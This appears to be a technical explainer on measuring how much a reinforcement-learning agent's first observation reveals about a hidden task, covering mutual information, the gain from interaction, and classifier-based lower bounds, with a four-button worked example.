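# How much of a task's identity an RL agent's first observation reveals, and how to measure it

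## What does it mean for a first observation to reveal the task?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent interacts with an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot arm, in episodes. At the start of each episode, the environment gives the agent a first observation. The agent acts, receives a new observation and perhaps a reward, and repeats this until the episode ends. In the simplest case, every episode poses the same task. Many benchmarks instead change something between episodes, such as the goal's location or an object's weight, and the agent has to find out what changed.

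A first observation can reveal the task if, for example, a goal marker is in view of the camera or each task has its own background colour. An agent that trains on enough episodes can learn to use the cue. It can then do well without working out the task through its own actions, which designers of these benchmarks often claim is necessary. Judging that claim requires knowing how much the first observation reveals, which information theory can measure.

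### A family of tasks

The standard model of a single task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes an episode as one draw from the starting distribution followed by a fixed number of transitions. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less.

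Adding a variable to an MDP gives a family of tasks. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) called this variable the context in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. Each value of the context has its own MDP, and these MDPs share states and actions but may differ in transitions, rewards and starting distribution. Their motivating example was a website whose visitors click differently depending on age and gender, which are hidden and have to be inferred from the pages they visit. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) had already introduced a closely related model in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, motivated by control problems such as swinging a bat of unknown length. In that model, a hidden parameter θ sets the dynamics. The environment draws θ from a prior distribution at the start of each instance, and θ stays fixed until the next instance.

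The task parameter θ, in the sense that matters here, is any variable that the environment draws once per episode and then holds fixed, and that sets the goal, the rewards or the dynamics. It is narrower than some uses of "context". Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, let the context be a seed, an ID or a parameter vector. A seed fixes one concrete instance of a generated environment, a level, down to its decoration, and two levels with different walls may well share the same θ. (An agent may also recognise a level it has memorised, which is a different feat from reading θ off the scene.)

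The first observation, o0, is everything the agent receives before its first action, including the camera image and any text instruction or list of goal coordinates. The history at a later moment is all the observations, actions and rewards up to then.

How does θ get into o0? *NASimJax* (2026), a training framework for simulated penetration testing, writes the joint distribution of context c and starting state s0 as p(c, s0) = p(c) · ρ0,c(s0). The subscript c on ρ means that the starting state can depend on the task. The framework's observation function carries the same subscript. So there are two channels, and the probability of a first observation under a given task adds up over both:

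p(o0|θ) = Σ p(s0|θ) · p(o0|s0, θ), summed over the starting states s0.

If a robot always starts next to the drawer it must open, the first factor reveals the task. The second factor reveals it when every task has the same starting states but a different floor colour. Hallak and colleagues' definition lets the starting distribution depend on the context, but their analysis assumes that it does not, "maintaining the hardness of the problem". The definition by Doshi-Velez and Konidaris lists no starting distribution, so a benchmark could satisfy it and still begin each task in a state that reveals the task.

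Designers sometimes include task information in o0 on purpose. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, what the agent is allowed to see depends on what the experimenter wants to study. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revision of the benchmark, lets the multi-task agent observe the goal location and a task descriptor, and contrasts this with meta-RL, where the agent has to gather experience and adapt. *METTA* (2026) follows the usual convention for ML1, one of the benchmark's meta-learning settings, and masks the goal coordinates so that the agent must infer them through interaction. Leakage means information about θ in o0 that the designer meant to withhold, so a goal vector accidentally left unmasked would be a total leak in ML1 but a visible goal vector is not a leak in the multi-task setting.

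### Two ways to succeed

Meta-RL trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one from the same family. Beck and colleagues illustrate it with an agent at the centre of a circle and a goal somewhere on the circumference. An agent that knows where the goal is walks straight there, while one that doesn't spends most of its effort searching the edge. Suppose the designer meant to hide the goal, but it casts a faint shadow in the first camera frame. After enough training, the agent may learn to find the shadow and walk straight to the goal, and the benchmark will count this as a success at meta-RL even though the agent didn't have to search.

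The agent that reads the shadow follows a first-frame policy, meaning that it fixes its course of action from o0 and never revises its view of the task. An adaptive policy may use the whole history. The two differ in where the agent's knowledge of the task comes from, and clever-looking movement is a poor guide to which one an agent follows. An agent that walks once around the full circle, whatever happens, also follows a first-frame policy. It will pass over the goal at some point without having inferred anything.

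Hallak and colleagues describe a procedure for inferring the context from interaction. It sorts past episodes into groups, one per context. In a new episode, the agent explores for a while, assigns the partial record to one of the groups, and then exploits that group's policy. They note that each new episode carries a guaranteed loss until the agent has identified the context. This is because their starting state does not reveal the context. If it did, the agent would avoid the loss and appear to learn remarkably fast.

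A final score cannot separate these cases because it reduces the episode to one number. The same ambiguity arises in research on language models. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning in models that receive a few worked examples in their prompt. A model that sees some film reviews and the labels "positive" and "negative" can recognise sentiment classification, a task that appeared many times in its pre-training data, and answer well without using which label belongs to which review. The study manipulated the labels to separate recognition from learning, and in one set-up replaced them with characters that have no clear meaning.

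Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) found direct evidence that trained systems take the shortcut when it is available. In *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, they studied supervised meta-learning, where a system gets a few labelled examples of a new task and must then label new inputs. In one of their problems, the input is a picture of a rotated object, the label is the angle of rotation from that object's standard pose, and each object is a separate task. The examples are meant to show the system the standard pose. With few training objects, though, a network can recognise the object in the picture, recall its standard pose and ignore the examples. Its training error is then low, but it fails on new objects because it has never learned to use the examples. Yin and colleagues report that two well-known methods, MAML and conditional neural processes, often ended up in this state and in some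 cases performed almost at random on new tasks.

This closely parallels RL. The test picture corresponds to o0 and the labelled examples to the history, except that an RL agent has to collect its own examples by acting. Anyone who says that an agent learned to adapt is predicting that it will also adapt in tasks where the cue is missing. If the agent learned to read shadows instead, that prediction is wrong, and the agent's score was never evidence for it.

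Varying the task is therefore not enough to show that a benchmark tests task inference. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about environments with randomised physics, where the states an agent visits may already reveal the hidden context. A better sign is that performance rises as information about the task builds up in the history, which *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls in-context improvement. The survey also reports a deflationary hypothesis that early agents of this type merely identified the most similar training task and acted as if they were in it. Even then, they would have inferred that task from their own interaction history, though this is a modest kind of learning.

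### Entropy and mutual information

Start with a single outcome. If it had probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. A certain outcome has a surprise of 0 bits, heads on a fair coin 1 bit, one particular option out of four equally likely ones 2 bits. The entropy of θ is the average surprise over all its values:

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ).

The entropy of N equally likely tasks is log₂ N bits. It is lower if one task is much more common than the others, because a guess is then right more often. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.443 bits.

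Seeing a particular first observation changes the probabilities from p(θ) to p(θ|o0), and the new probabilities have an entropy of their own. The conditional entropy H(θ|o0) is the average of these entropies over all first observations, each weighted by how often it occurs. Mutual information is the drop from the one to the other:

I(θ;o0) = H(θ) − H(θ|o0).

I(θ;o0) lies between 0 and H(θ). It is 0 when o0 has the same distribution under every task, so that neither of the two channels above carries information about the task. It equals H(θ) when each possible first observation occurs under only one task, so that o0 identifies the task. Most environments fall in between. Monteiro and colleagues point out that two different contexts can produce the same observation, in which case a policy cannot always identify its context. This kind of overlap between tasks keeps I(θ;o0) below H(θ).

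The measure describes the environment and how it samples tasks. It sets an upper bound on what any agent could learn about θ from the first frame, though a given agent may learn much less. A single pixel that always matches the task counts as much as a printed instruction.

### Four buttons and a lamp

Suppose an agent faces four buttons and has 20 presses. One button, θ, gives 1 point per press, and the others give nothing. The environment picks θ uniformly at random and keeps it fixed for the whole episode. In the first frame, a lamp lights over one of the buttons. With probability q, that button is θ. Otherwise, it is one of the other three, chosen uniformly at random.

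You can't tell from the score alone whether an agent used the lamp. An agent that ignores the lamp and finds the rewarded button on its second press finishes with 19 points, and so does an agent that reads a perfectly reliable lamp but presses the wrong button once.

Before the first frame H(θ) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. By symmetry the lamp is equally likely to light over each button, so after seeing it an observer who knows q should give the lit button probability q and each of the others (1 − q)/3. Hence

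I(θ;o0) = 2 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/3) bits,

where a term with probability zero counts as zero. Take q = 0.7. The lit button has probability 0.7 and a surprise of 0.515 bits; each unlit button has probability 0.1 and a surprise of 3.322 bits. The average is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 3.322 ≈ 1.357 bits. That leaves 2 − 1.357 ≈ 0.643 bits as the information in the frame.

| q | Probability of the lit button, and of each other button | H(θ\|o0), bits | I(θ;o0), bits |
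|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1/3 | 1.585 | 0.415 |
| 0.25 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.1 | 1.357 | 0.643 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the q = 0 row, the lamp never lights over the paying button, so it rules out one button in every episode and reveals 0.415 bits. A designer might mistake this lamp for an uninformative decoy. It is uninformative only at q = 0.25, where it lights over the paying button as often as it would by chance.

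The figure is also an average, so quite different environments can share it. A lamp could stay dark in 68% of episodes, whatever the task, and always be right when it lights. It would then yield 2 bits, enough to identify the task, in 32% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Its average would be 0.64 bits, practically the same as for the lamp with q = 0.7, which gives the agent a decent hint in every episode.

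An agent's belief is the probability it should give to each task, given everything so far. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) write this belief as proportional to the product of the task's prior probability, the probability of the starting state under that task, and one factor for each later transition and reward. The first observation enters through the starting-state probability, before the agent has done anything. They also show that an optimal agent needs only the current state and this belief to choose its next action, at least when the task is the only part of the state the agent can't observe.

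With q = 0.7, the agent's belief after the first frame is 0.7 for the lit button and 0.1 for each of the others. If the agent presses the lit button and gets a reward, it becomes certain of θ. If it gets no reward, which happens in 30% of episodes, the three remaining buttons are equally likely and the uncertainty rises from 1.357 to 1.585 bits. A single observation can therefore increase uncertainty, although observations can't do so on average. After this press, about 0.475 bits remain on average, so the first frame supplied 0.643 of the original 2 bits and the press another 0.881. With q = 1 the press would have supplied nothing, and with q = 0.25 everything the agent learns about θ comes from pressing.

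All of this assumes an observer who knows q. Humplik and colleagues train a network to approximate the belief, using many episodes that the designer has labeled with the true task. An ordinary RL agent can learn the same regularity from its rewards, but more slowly. An agent that encounters the buttons for the first time can't use the 0.643 bits until it has seen enough episodes to learn how often the lamp is right.

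## Should one measure the task's identity, the best action or the value of knowing?

The lamp with q = 0.7 reveals 0.643 bits about which of the four buttons earns points. This figure doesn't measure how many points an agent can earn from the lamp alone, or how many more it can earn by observing the results of its presses. A designer who claims that agents must learn by acting is making a claim about those extra points.

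### What the lamp is worth

A first-frame policy must choose all 20 presses right after seeing the lamp. The expected points from each press equal the probability that the chosen button gives a point, so the best plan is to press the most probable button all 20 times. When q is at least 0.25, that is the lit button, and the expected return is 20q points: 5 at q = 0.25, 14 at q = 0.7 and 20 at q = 1.

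An adaptive policy also starts with the lit button, but it tries a new button after each press that earns nothing and stays with the first one that earns a point. It scores 20 points if the first button is right, 19 if the second is, 18 if the third is, and 17 if it misses three times. When the lamp is wrong, scores of 19, 18 and 17 are equally likely and average 18. The expected return is therefore 20q + 18(1 − q), or 18.5, 19.4 and 20 points for the same three lamps.

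The gain from interaction is the return of the best adaptive policy minus the return of the best first-frame policy. Here it is 18(1 − q), which is 13.5, 5.4 and 0 points for q = 0.25, 0.7 and 1. It can't be negative, because an adaptive policy can ignore everything after the first frame.

| Lamp | I(θ;o0), bits | Best first-frame return | Best adaptive return | Gain from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
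| q = 0.25 | 0 | 5 | 18.5 | 13.5 |
| q = 0 | 0.415 | 6.7 | 19 | 12.3 |
| Dark in 68% of episodes, otherwise right | 0.64 | 9.8 | 19.0 | 9.2 |
| q = 0.7 | 0.643 | 14 | 19.4 | 5.4 |
| q = 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The mostly dark lamp and the lamp with q = 0.7 carry almost the same information, but interaction gains the agent 9.2 points with the mostly dark lamp and 5.4 with the other. The gain is larger with the mostly dark lamp because the agent has to search from scratch in most episodes.

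A perfect lamp raises the best first-frame return by 15 points over a useless lamp, but it raises the best adaptive return by only 1.5. A designer who looks only at the scores of strong agents could therefore easily miss that the first frame fully reveals the task.

One can also measure the information in o0 about the best action, which is a middle option between the task's identity and the gain in points. Let a*(θ) be the action an agent would take if it knew θ. Since a* depends only on θ, I(a*;o0) cannot exceed I(θ;o0). The two are equal in the button example, because each task has a different best button. They differ when several tasks have the same best action.

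### Four cases where the measures disagree

Suppose that the leftmost button is always the one that gives points, and that θ, the number of points per press, is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. A display in the first frame shows θ, so the frame reveals all 2 bits of θ but nothing about the best action, which never varies. The gain from interaction is zero and stays zero if the designer covers the display, so hiding θ would not turn the environment into a test of inference.

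Suppose the room again has four buttons, one of them rewarded, and no lamp. The designer now adds one of 1,024 wallpapers, which has no effect on the reward. Each combination of wallpaper and rewarded button is a separate task, so there are 4,096 equally likely tasks. Seeing the wallpaper narrows these down to four, so the first frame reveals 10 of the 12 bits of θ. But it reveals nothing about which button to press, and the gain from interaction is still 13.5 points. Anyone who judged this benchmark by I(θ;o0) would wrongly reject it.

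In the third case, an agent stands in the middle of a room with a hidden goal in one of its four corners. The corners look alike, so I(θ;o0) is zero. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode. A policy that visits all four corners in an order chosen in advance always finds the goal if the episode is long enough. An adaptive policy can't do better, even if the reward shrinks with every step, because an agent that finds a corner empty learns only that it should try the next one, where the fixed round goes anyway. (A first-frame policy may still steer around furniture, although the current state can carry evidence about the task.) If the goal kept giving reward while the agent stood on it, an adaptive agent would stay there while the fixed round moved on, so the gain would be positive. This is why a fixed round of the buttons earns only 5 points out of 20.

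Real benchmarks come close to this. In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) complained that Meta-World and a popular task in which a simulated runner must match a target speed mainly vary the rewards, so that the best way to explore is to try every behaviour in turn. Their agents explore in a separate episode and use what they find in later ones, so interaction still helps, but the search itself requires no inference.

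In the last and simplest case, the agent gets one press instead of 20 and the lamp is off. The first frame reveals neither bit of θ, and the best possible policy earns 0.25 points. The gain from interaction is zero because the agent has no second press in which to use what it learned from the first. With the same first frame, the gain is 0.25 points for two presses, 0.75 for three and 13.5 for 20.

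*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) studies this effect in a bandit, a row of slot-machine levers with unknown rewards. One of the two levers always gives a reward of 0. The environment draws the other lever's average reward once per episode from a normal distribution with mean −1, and adds noise to each pull. Nothing the agent sees at the start depends on the draw, yet the best policy often never tries the uncertain lever, either because good draws are too rare or because the noise is too large for the agent to recognise one in the pulls it has. Longer episodes shrink the range of settings where this holds.

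Lange and Sprekeler also trained recurrent neural networks on the problem, and the networks largely followed the theory. But when the researchers trained 1,000 networks from different random starting points near the boundary, where exploring was slightly better, some never tried the uncertain lever. The gain from interaction is a property of the environment, and an agent may fail to achieve it.

Low information in the first frame is therefore neither necessary for interaction to matter, as the wallpaper shows, nor sufficient, as the corners and the single press show. Measuring information about the best action instead of the task fixes only the wallpaper case. In the corner room and with the single press, the frame reveals nothing about the best action either, and the gain is still zero. However, if o0 identifies θ completely, the gain must be zero, since nothing about the task is left to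 learn.

### Why more bits can be worth less

The disagreement can appear even in a single decision, without episodes or exploration. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. The situation is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. One action earns a point in situation 1, another earns a point in situation 2, and no action earns anything in situation 0. The agent may look at one of two signals before it acts. The first carries about 0.31 bits about the situation and the second about 0.66 bits. The agent earns 1/2 on average with the first signal but only 3/8 with the second, the same as with no signal. The second signal is useful for identifying situation 0, where the choice of action makes no difference.

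*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) lists three ways to rank signals: computing what each signal is worth in a fixed decision problem, looking for a ranking that holds in every decision problem, or quantifying the content of the signal itself. The second is the Blackwell order, named after the statistician David Blackwell. Signal B is a garbling of signal A if one could produce B by adding noise to A. Blackwell's theorem states that A is at least as valuable as B in every decision problem exactly when B is a garbling of A.

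A lamp with q = 0.7 is a garbling (a noisier copy) of a perfect lamp, so it can't be more useful than the perfect lamp under any rewards. The mostly dark lamp and the lamp with q = 0.7 are not garblings of each other. The lamp with q = 0.7 never gives certainty, and filling in the mostly dark lamp's dark episodes with random guesses gives a lamp that is right only 49% of the time. Each is therefore more useful than the other under some rewards. In the original game, the lamp with q = 0.7 is more useful. If the agent may instead press once or not at all, and loses 10 points for a wrong press, the mostly dark lamp is more useful. It lets the agent score 0.32 points on average, while with q = 0.7 the agent should not press and scores 0. Unless one first frame is a garbling of another, which one reveals more useful information depends on the rewards.

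### Enough to identify, enough to control

Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, name these two standards and apply them to an encoder, a network that compresses a stretch of experience O into a code Z. The encoder is observation sufficient if I(θ;Z) = I(θ;O), meaning that compression loses no information about the task θ. It is control sufficient in the weak sense if some policy that sees only Z and the current state achieves the same average return as the best policy that knows θ. The strong sense uses Q-values, where a Q-value is the best return still achievable after a given action in a given state. The Q-values computed from Z must match the true ones for every task, not just on average.

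Their example of the gap is a one-step bandit with two tasks and two actions. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns −1, and a hint points to the correct task with probability p. A code that preserves the hint is observation sufficient for any p. The best policy using that code earns |2p − 1| on average, which is 0.4 at p = 0.7, while an agent that knew the task would earn 1. Observation sufficiency therefore shows that the encoder preserved the information in the hint, but doesn't measure how informative the hint was.

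If the first frame satisfies weak control sufficiency, meaning a policy using o0 earns as much as one that knows θ, interaction adds nothing. But interaction can also add nothing when the first frame is insufficient. In the one-step bandit, a policy using the hint earns 0.6 points less than the task allows, yet the gain from interaction is zero because the episode ends before the agent can learn anything.

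Gu and colleagues also argue that strong control sufficiency implies observation sufficiency. Their proof assumes that different tasks have different Q-values, which is false for the wallpaper tasks. There, a code that records the rewarded button but not the wallpaper gets every Q-value right and still loses 10 bits. The strong standard can also be too strict, because it requires the agent to know how many points the leftmost button gives, although no decision depends on it. The weak standard seems better for judging a benchmark.

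Another theorem in the paper looks too strong. It states that a code allows the optimal return exactly when it holds all the information about the task that the trajectory contains. In the paper's bandit, a code can hold all of this information and still yield a return of 0.4 instead of 1. In the corner room, a policy with an empty code earns the maximum return, even though the trajectory eventually reveals where the goal was.

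Liu and colleagues offer a more direct way to count only the bits that matter. They give each training problem an ID, μ, and look for the code z with the smallest I(z;μ) that lets a policy earn the maximum return in every problem. The minimum is 0 bits for the button whose payment varies and 2 bits for the 4,096 wallpaper tasks. The method also resolves ties, because it can treat two equally good policies as one.

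One of their test environments is a grid with four coloured buses, each of which goes to a different possible goal. The destinations change from problem to problem, with 4! = 24 arrangements, or about 4.6 bits if all are equally likely. The destinations of the grey buses also change, but no agent needs those buses, so their arrangement adds bits to μ and none to z. Being ready for any goal takes all 4.6 bits, but an agent that already knows its goal only needs to know which bus goes there, which takes 2 bits.

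To train the exploring agent, Liu and colleagues use a lower bound on the information about z in a trajectory τ. It relies on a decoder q, a network that guesses z from what the agent has seen so far:

I(τ;z) ≥ H(z) + E[log q(z|s0)] + E[Σ log (q(z|τ up to t+1) / q(z|τ up to t))].

The middle term depends on how well the decoder can guess z from the starting state s0, and the sum adds what each later step contributes. Only the sum depends on how the agent explores, so the agent's reward includes the sum and omits the first two terms. Someone measuring leakage would keep those two terms. If the agent sees s0 in full, together they give a lower-bound estimate of the decision-relevant information in the first observation.

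They also report the best return achievable without exploration, which serves as the best first-frame return. In the bus environment, two established methods got exactly this return by walking to the goal without learning where the buses went, while the new method reached the optimum. The gap between this return and the optimum approximates the gain from interaction, and its size shows that the environment rewards exploration even though two of the agents didn't explore. However, the minimal code measures relevance, not gain. If only a single press were allowed, it would still count 2 bits that no agent could acquire in time.

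It matters which variable the bits are about, too. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, examined three common recipes for learning a compact representation Z of the environment's state. Each recipe maximises a different mutual information:

- Forward information, I(Zt+1; Zt, At), measures how well the current representation and action predict the next representation.
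- State-only information, I(Zt+k; Zt), leaves out the action.
- Inverse information, I(At; Zt+k | Zt), measures how well two representations identify the action taken between them.

Maximising forward information provably preserves what an agent needs for optimal control, whatever the reward. The other two objectives can fail to do this. In small counterexamples, a representation maximises its objective but merges two states that require different actions, and the resulting policy earns 0.5 instead of 1.

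The failures also appeared in a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. The agent controls the paddle but not the fruit, so a representation can identify the agent's actions perfectly without recording where the fruit is. The error in reading the fruit's position from the representation was 0.37 with inverse information and 0.1 with forward information. Agents that used inverse information also learned more slowly and earned lower returns in the end. In theory, adding information about the immediate reward doesn't fix the problem.

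Rakelly and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state, so their proofs don't cover hidden tasks. But their warning still applies, because many bits about one variable don't guarantee any bits about the variable that decides the return. Forward information is safe because it retains everything predictable, including irrelevant details such as wallpaper, which would also make it a poor measure of leakage.

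### Learning when the hint is partial

An agent in training doesn't yet know how reliable the lamp is, and a partial hint changes its learning problem in a way that neither bits nor returns measure.

Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2023) provide the theory in *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs*. A latent MDP is a finite family of M tasks in which the agent never observes θ directly. The paper adds a hint ι, which the agent receives before its first action and whose distribution depends on the task. In this report's terms, ι is the informative part of o0.

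They require the hint to be weakly revealing. Take any two beliefs v1 and v2 about which task is in force, each a list of M probabilities. The distributions of hints that the two beliefs predict must differ by at least

dTV(P(ι|v1), P(ι|v2)) ≥ (α/2) · ‖v1 − v2‖₁,

where dTV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, and the right-hand side adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. A perfect hint has α = 1 and a useless one α = 0. For the lamp, α works out as |4q − 1|/3, which is 0.6 at q = 0.7. The mostly dark lamp has α = 0.32, although it carries the same number of bits. And because the condition covers every pair of beliefs, a hint that singles out task 1 but never separates task 2 from task 3 has α = 0, however many bits it carries.

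One measure of learning is regret, the return of the best possible policy minus the learner's return, summed over K training episodes. In standard problems, regret grows like √K. Without any hint about the task, the worst-case regret in a latent MDP also contains a factor of about A^M, where A is the number of actions and M is the number of tasks. With ten actions and ten tasks, that factor is about ten billion.

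The hint can remove this factor if the learner is held to a weaker standard. Kwon and colleagues first compare the learner with the best policy that ignores the hint. (They call such policies blind, but these policies still learn from their own actions, so they count as adaptive here.) Measured against that policy, regret grows like √K, with no exponential factor. This standard is too lenient. In the button game, the best policy that ignores a lamp with q = 0.7 earns 18.5 points and the best one that uses it earns 19.4, so a learner that settles for the former loses 0.9 points in every episode.

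They prove that worst-case regret against the best policy that uses the hint must grow at least like the smaller of A^Ω(M)·√K and (A/α²)^(1/3)·K^(2/3), leaving out other factors. The exponent Ω(M) grows at least in proportion to M. A learner that avoids the exponential factor therefore has worst-case regret that grows at least like K^(2/3). To cut its average regret per episode to a tenth, it needs about 1,000 times as many episodes, compared with 100 times as many under √K. They also give an algorithm that achieves K^(2/3), with a regret bound proportional to 1/α². That bound is about 3.5 times as large for the mostly dark lamp as for the lamp with q = 0.7.

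The hard case behind the lower bound shows why the learner must either make exponentially many attempts or give up substantial reward. In at least a quarter of the episodes, the hint leaves a group of difficult tasks equally likely, and doing well requires one particular sequence of actions. Finding that sequence from these episodes alone takes exponentially many attempts. In the other episodes, the hint points to one easy task with probability at least 1/2, and an obvious action earns reward immediately. The difficult tasks have slightly unequal probabilities in these episodes, which lets the learner find the sequence much faster. But to use this information, the learner must pass up the obvious action, losing a substantial reward each time.

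So the learner has to explore in exactly the episodes where the hint makes exploring look pointless. To identify the sequence when its advantage is only ε, it needs on the order of 1/ε² such episodes, giving up reward in each. If it doesn't explore, it loses about ε in each of K episodes. The two losses balance when ε is about K^(−1/3), and both are then about K^(2/3). The algorithm therefore first records the hints while ignoring them when choosing actions, then computes a policy that uses them.

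Kwon, Mannor and colleagues (2024), in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable*, later found an efficient algorithm for latent MDPs with no hint and no other structural assumptions. It is efficient only for a small, fixed number of tasks, M, because the data it needs still grows exponentially with M. A matching lower bound shows that this growth is unavoidable in general. These are worst-case results about families of tasks designed to be hard, and a typical benchmark may be much easier. Still, they show that hiding a task completely and hiding it partly can be different learning problems, even when the best adaptive returns are almost the same.

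## How does a classifier trained on first frames estimate the information, and what can it miss?

The information in the lamp was easy to calculate because the designer of the button game chose how often the lamp is right. Nobody has written down such a probability for a typical benchmark. A first frame may have tens of thousands of pixels, and the cue may be a shadow or a starting angle that the benchmark's designer never noticed. But the designer can reset the environment as often as they like and knows which task it drew each time, so they can train a classifier to guess the task from the first frame alone. The classifier's performance on new frames gives a lower bound on I(θ;o0).

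### The procedure

For a benchmark with a finite set of tasks, the steps are:

1. Write down what θ is and how often the benchmark draws each value, and calculate H(θ) from these probabilities.
2. Draw tasks from that same distribution and reset the environment many times for each one, with a new random seed each time.
3. After each reset, store o0 and θ, and nothing else.
4. Split the stored pairs into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
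5. Train a classifier to give every task a probability, with the log loss as its training objective. Use the validation set to choose the network and decide when to stop.
6. Run the finished classifier once on the test set, and report H(θ), the log loss and the difference between them.

Step 3 can go wrong in two ways. If the agent also receives joint angles or a line of text, a classifier that gets only the camera image will miss what those inputs reveal about the task. A classifier can also use cues that no agent would receive, for instance if the image files for different tasks were compressed differently.

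A designer who cares about the best action rather than the task's identity can use a*(θ) as the label without changing anything else. The resulting estimate is a lower bound on I(a*;o0).

### Why the estimate is a lower bound

Let p(θ|o0) be the true probability of each task given the frame, and c(θ|o0) the probability that the classifier gives it. An observer who knew p and used it would have an average log loss of exactly H(θ|o0). The classifier's log loss is higher by the average mismatch between p and c:

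log loss = H(θ|o0) + E[KL(p ‖ c)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/c), summed over the tasks. It is zero if c equals p and positive otherwise. Putting this into the definition of mutual information gives

I(θ;o0) = H(θ) − log loss + E[KL(p ‖ c)] ≥ H(θ) − log loss.

The bound holds for any classifier, however bad, and falls short of the true information by exactly the average KL term. But the loss must be measured on frames not used in training, because a network can memorise its training frames, and its loss on them can then fall below H(θ|o0).

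In *Information Maximization in Noisy Channels*, Barber and Agakov (2003) derived this bound for messages sent over noisy channels. In one of their examples, M phone users each send one bit at the same moment, and a base station has to recover all the bits from the noisy sum of their signals. The entropy of the message is M bits by construction, so only the decoder has to be evaluated. Barber and Agakov used the bound to compare decoders, and a few were so poor that their bounds were negative. A benchmark designer likewise knows the entropy of θ, having chosen its distribution.

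### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

If the lamp lights the correct button 70% of the time, two classifiers that always predict the lit button are both 70% accurate.

The first classifier gives a probability of 0.7 to the lit button and 0.1 to each of the others. Its log loss is 1.357 bits, so the estimate is 2 − 1.357 = 0.643 bits, which is all the information there is. The second classifier gives 0.99 to the lit button and splits the remaining 0.01 among the others. Its log loss is 0.01 bits when the lamp is right and 8.23 bits when it is wrong, which averages to about 2.48 bits and gives an estimate of −0.48 bits. A classifier that ignored the frame and gave every button 1/4 would do better, with a loss of 2 bits and an estimate of zero.

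The first classifier is calibrated, meaning that when it gives a task a probability of 0.7, that task is correct 70% of the time. The second is overconfident, as neural networks often are when trained for too long. Their log loss can rise while their accuracy stays the same.

Temperature scaling can improve calibration with little compute. It divides the logarithms of the classifier's probabilities by a constant chosen on the validation set, then exponentiates the results and rescales them to add up to 1. Dividing by about 2.93 turns the second classifier into the first and raises its estimate from −0.48 to 0.643 bits. Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier informative, because the one that always gives 1/4 is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about the task.

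### What accuracy alone can show

Many papers report only a classifier's accuracy. Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, turns an accuracy into a bound on the information. Suppose someone knows the classifier's guess and wants to find out the true task. They first need to learn whether the guess was right, which takes h(e) bits on average, where e is the error rate and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). If it was wrong, they need to learn which of the other N − 1 tasks is the true one, which takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. So

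I(θ;o0) ≥ H(θ) − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1).

For an accuracy of 70% on four buttons, the lower bound is 2 − 0.881 − 0.475 ≈ 0.643 bits. The bound is the same for the overconfident and calibrated classifiers because the inequality doesn't use their probabilities. With 50 equally likely tasks, an accuracy of 90% means that the first frame carries at least 4.6 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify the task.

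The bound can be very loose, however:

| Lamp | I(θ;o0), bits | Best possible accuracy | Bound from accuracy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.25 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| q = 0 | 0.415 | 33% | 0.025 |
| Dark in 68% of episodes, otherwise right | 0.64 | 49% | 0.19 |
| q = 0.7 | 0.643 | 70% | 0.643 |

Fano's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every frame leaves the same uncertainty and all the wrong answers are equally likely. The lamp with q = 0.7 fits this case. The mostly dark lamp identifies the task with certainty in some episodes and gives no information in the others, which its accuracy of 49% doesn't show. A calibrated classifier's log loss would recover the full 0.64 bits. Accuracy is even less informative for the lamp with q = 0, because ruling out one button barely improves a guess.

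### Unequal and continuous tasks

Suppose one of the four buttons is the rewarded one in 90% of episodes and the others split the remaining 10% equally. A classifier that always names the common button is right 90% of the time without looking at the frame. H(θ) is 0.63 bits, and a classifier that gives each button its actual frequency also has a log loss of 0.63 bits, so the estimate is correctly zero. But someone who assumed equal frequencies and subtracted the loss from 2 bits would wrongly report 1.37 bits of leakage.

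A designer may want equal numbers of training frames for each task so that the classifier sees enough of the rare ones. They then have to multiply each task's predicted probability by the ratio of its benchmark frequency to its training frequency, rescale the results to sum to 1, and weight the test losses by the same ratios. If the generator is too complicated to calculate H(θ) directly, they can draw many tasks without rendering any frames and use the observed frequencies. This tends to underestimate H(θ), which makes the information estimate conservative.

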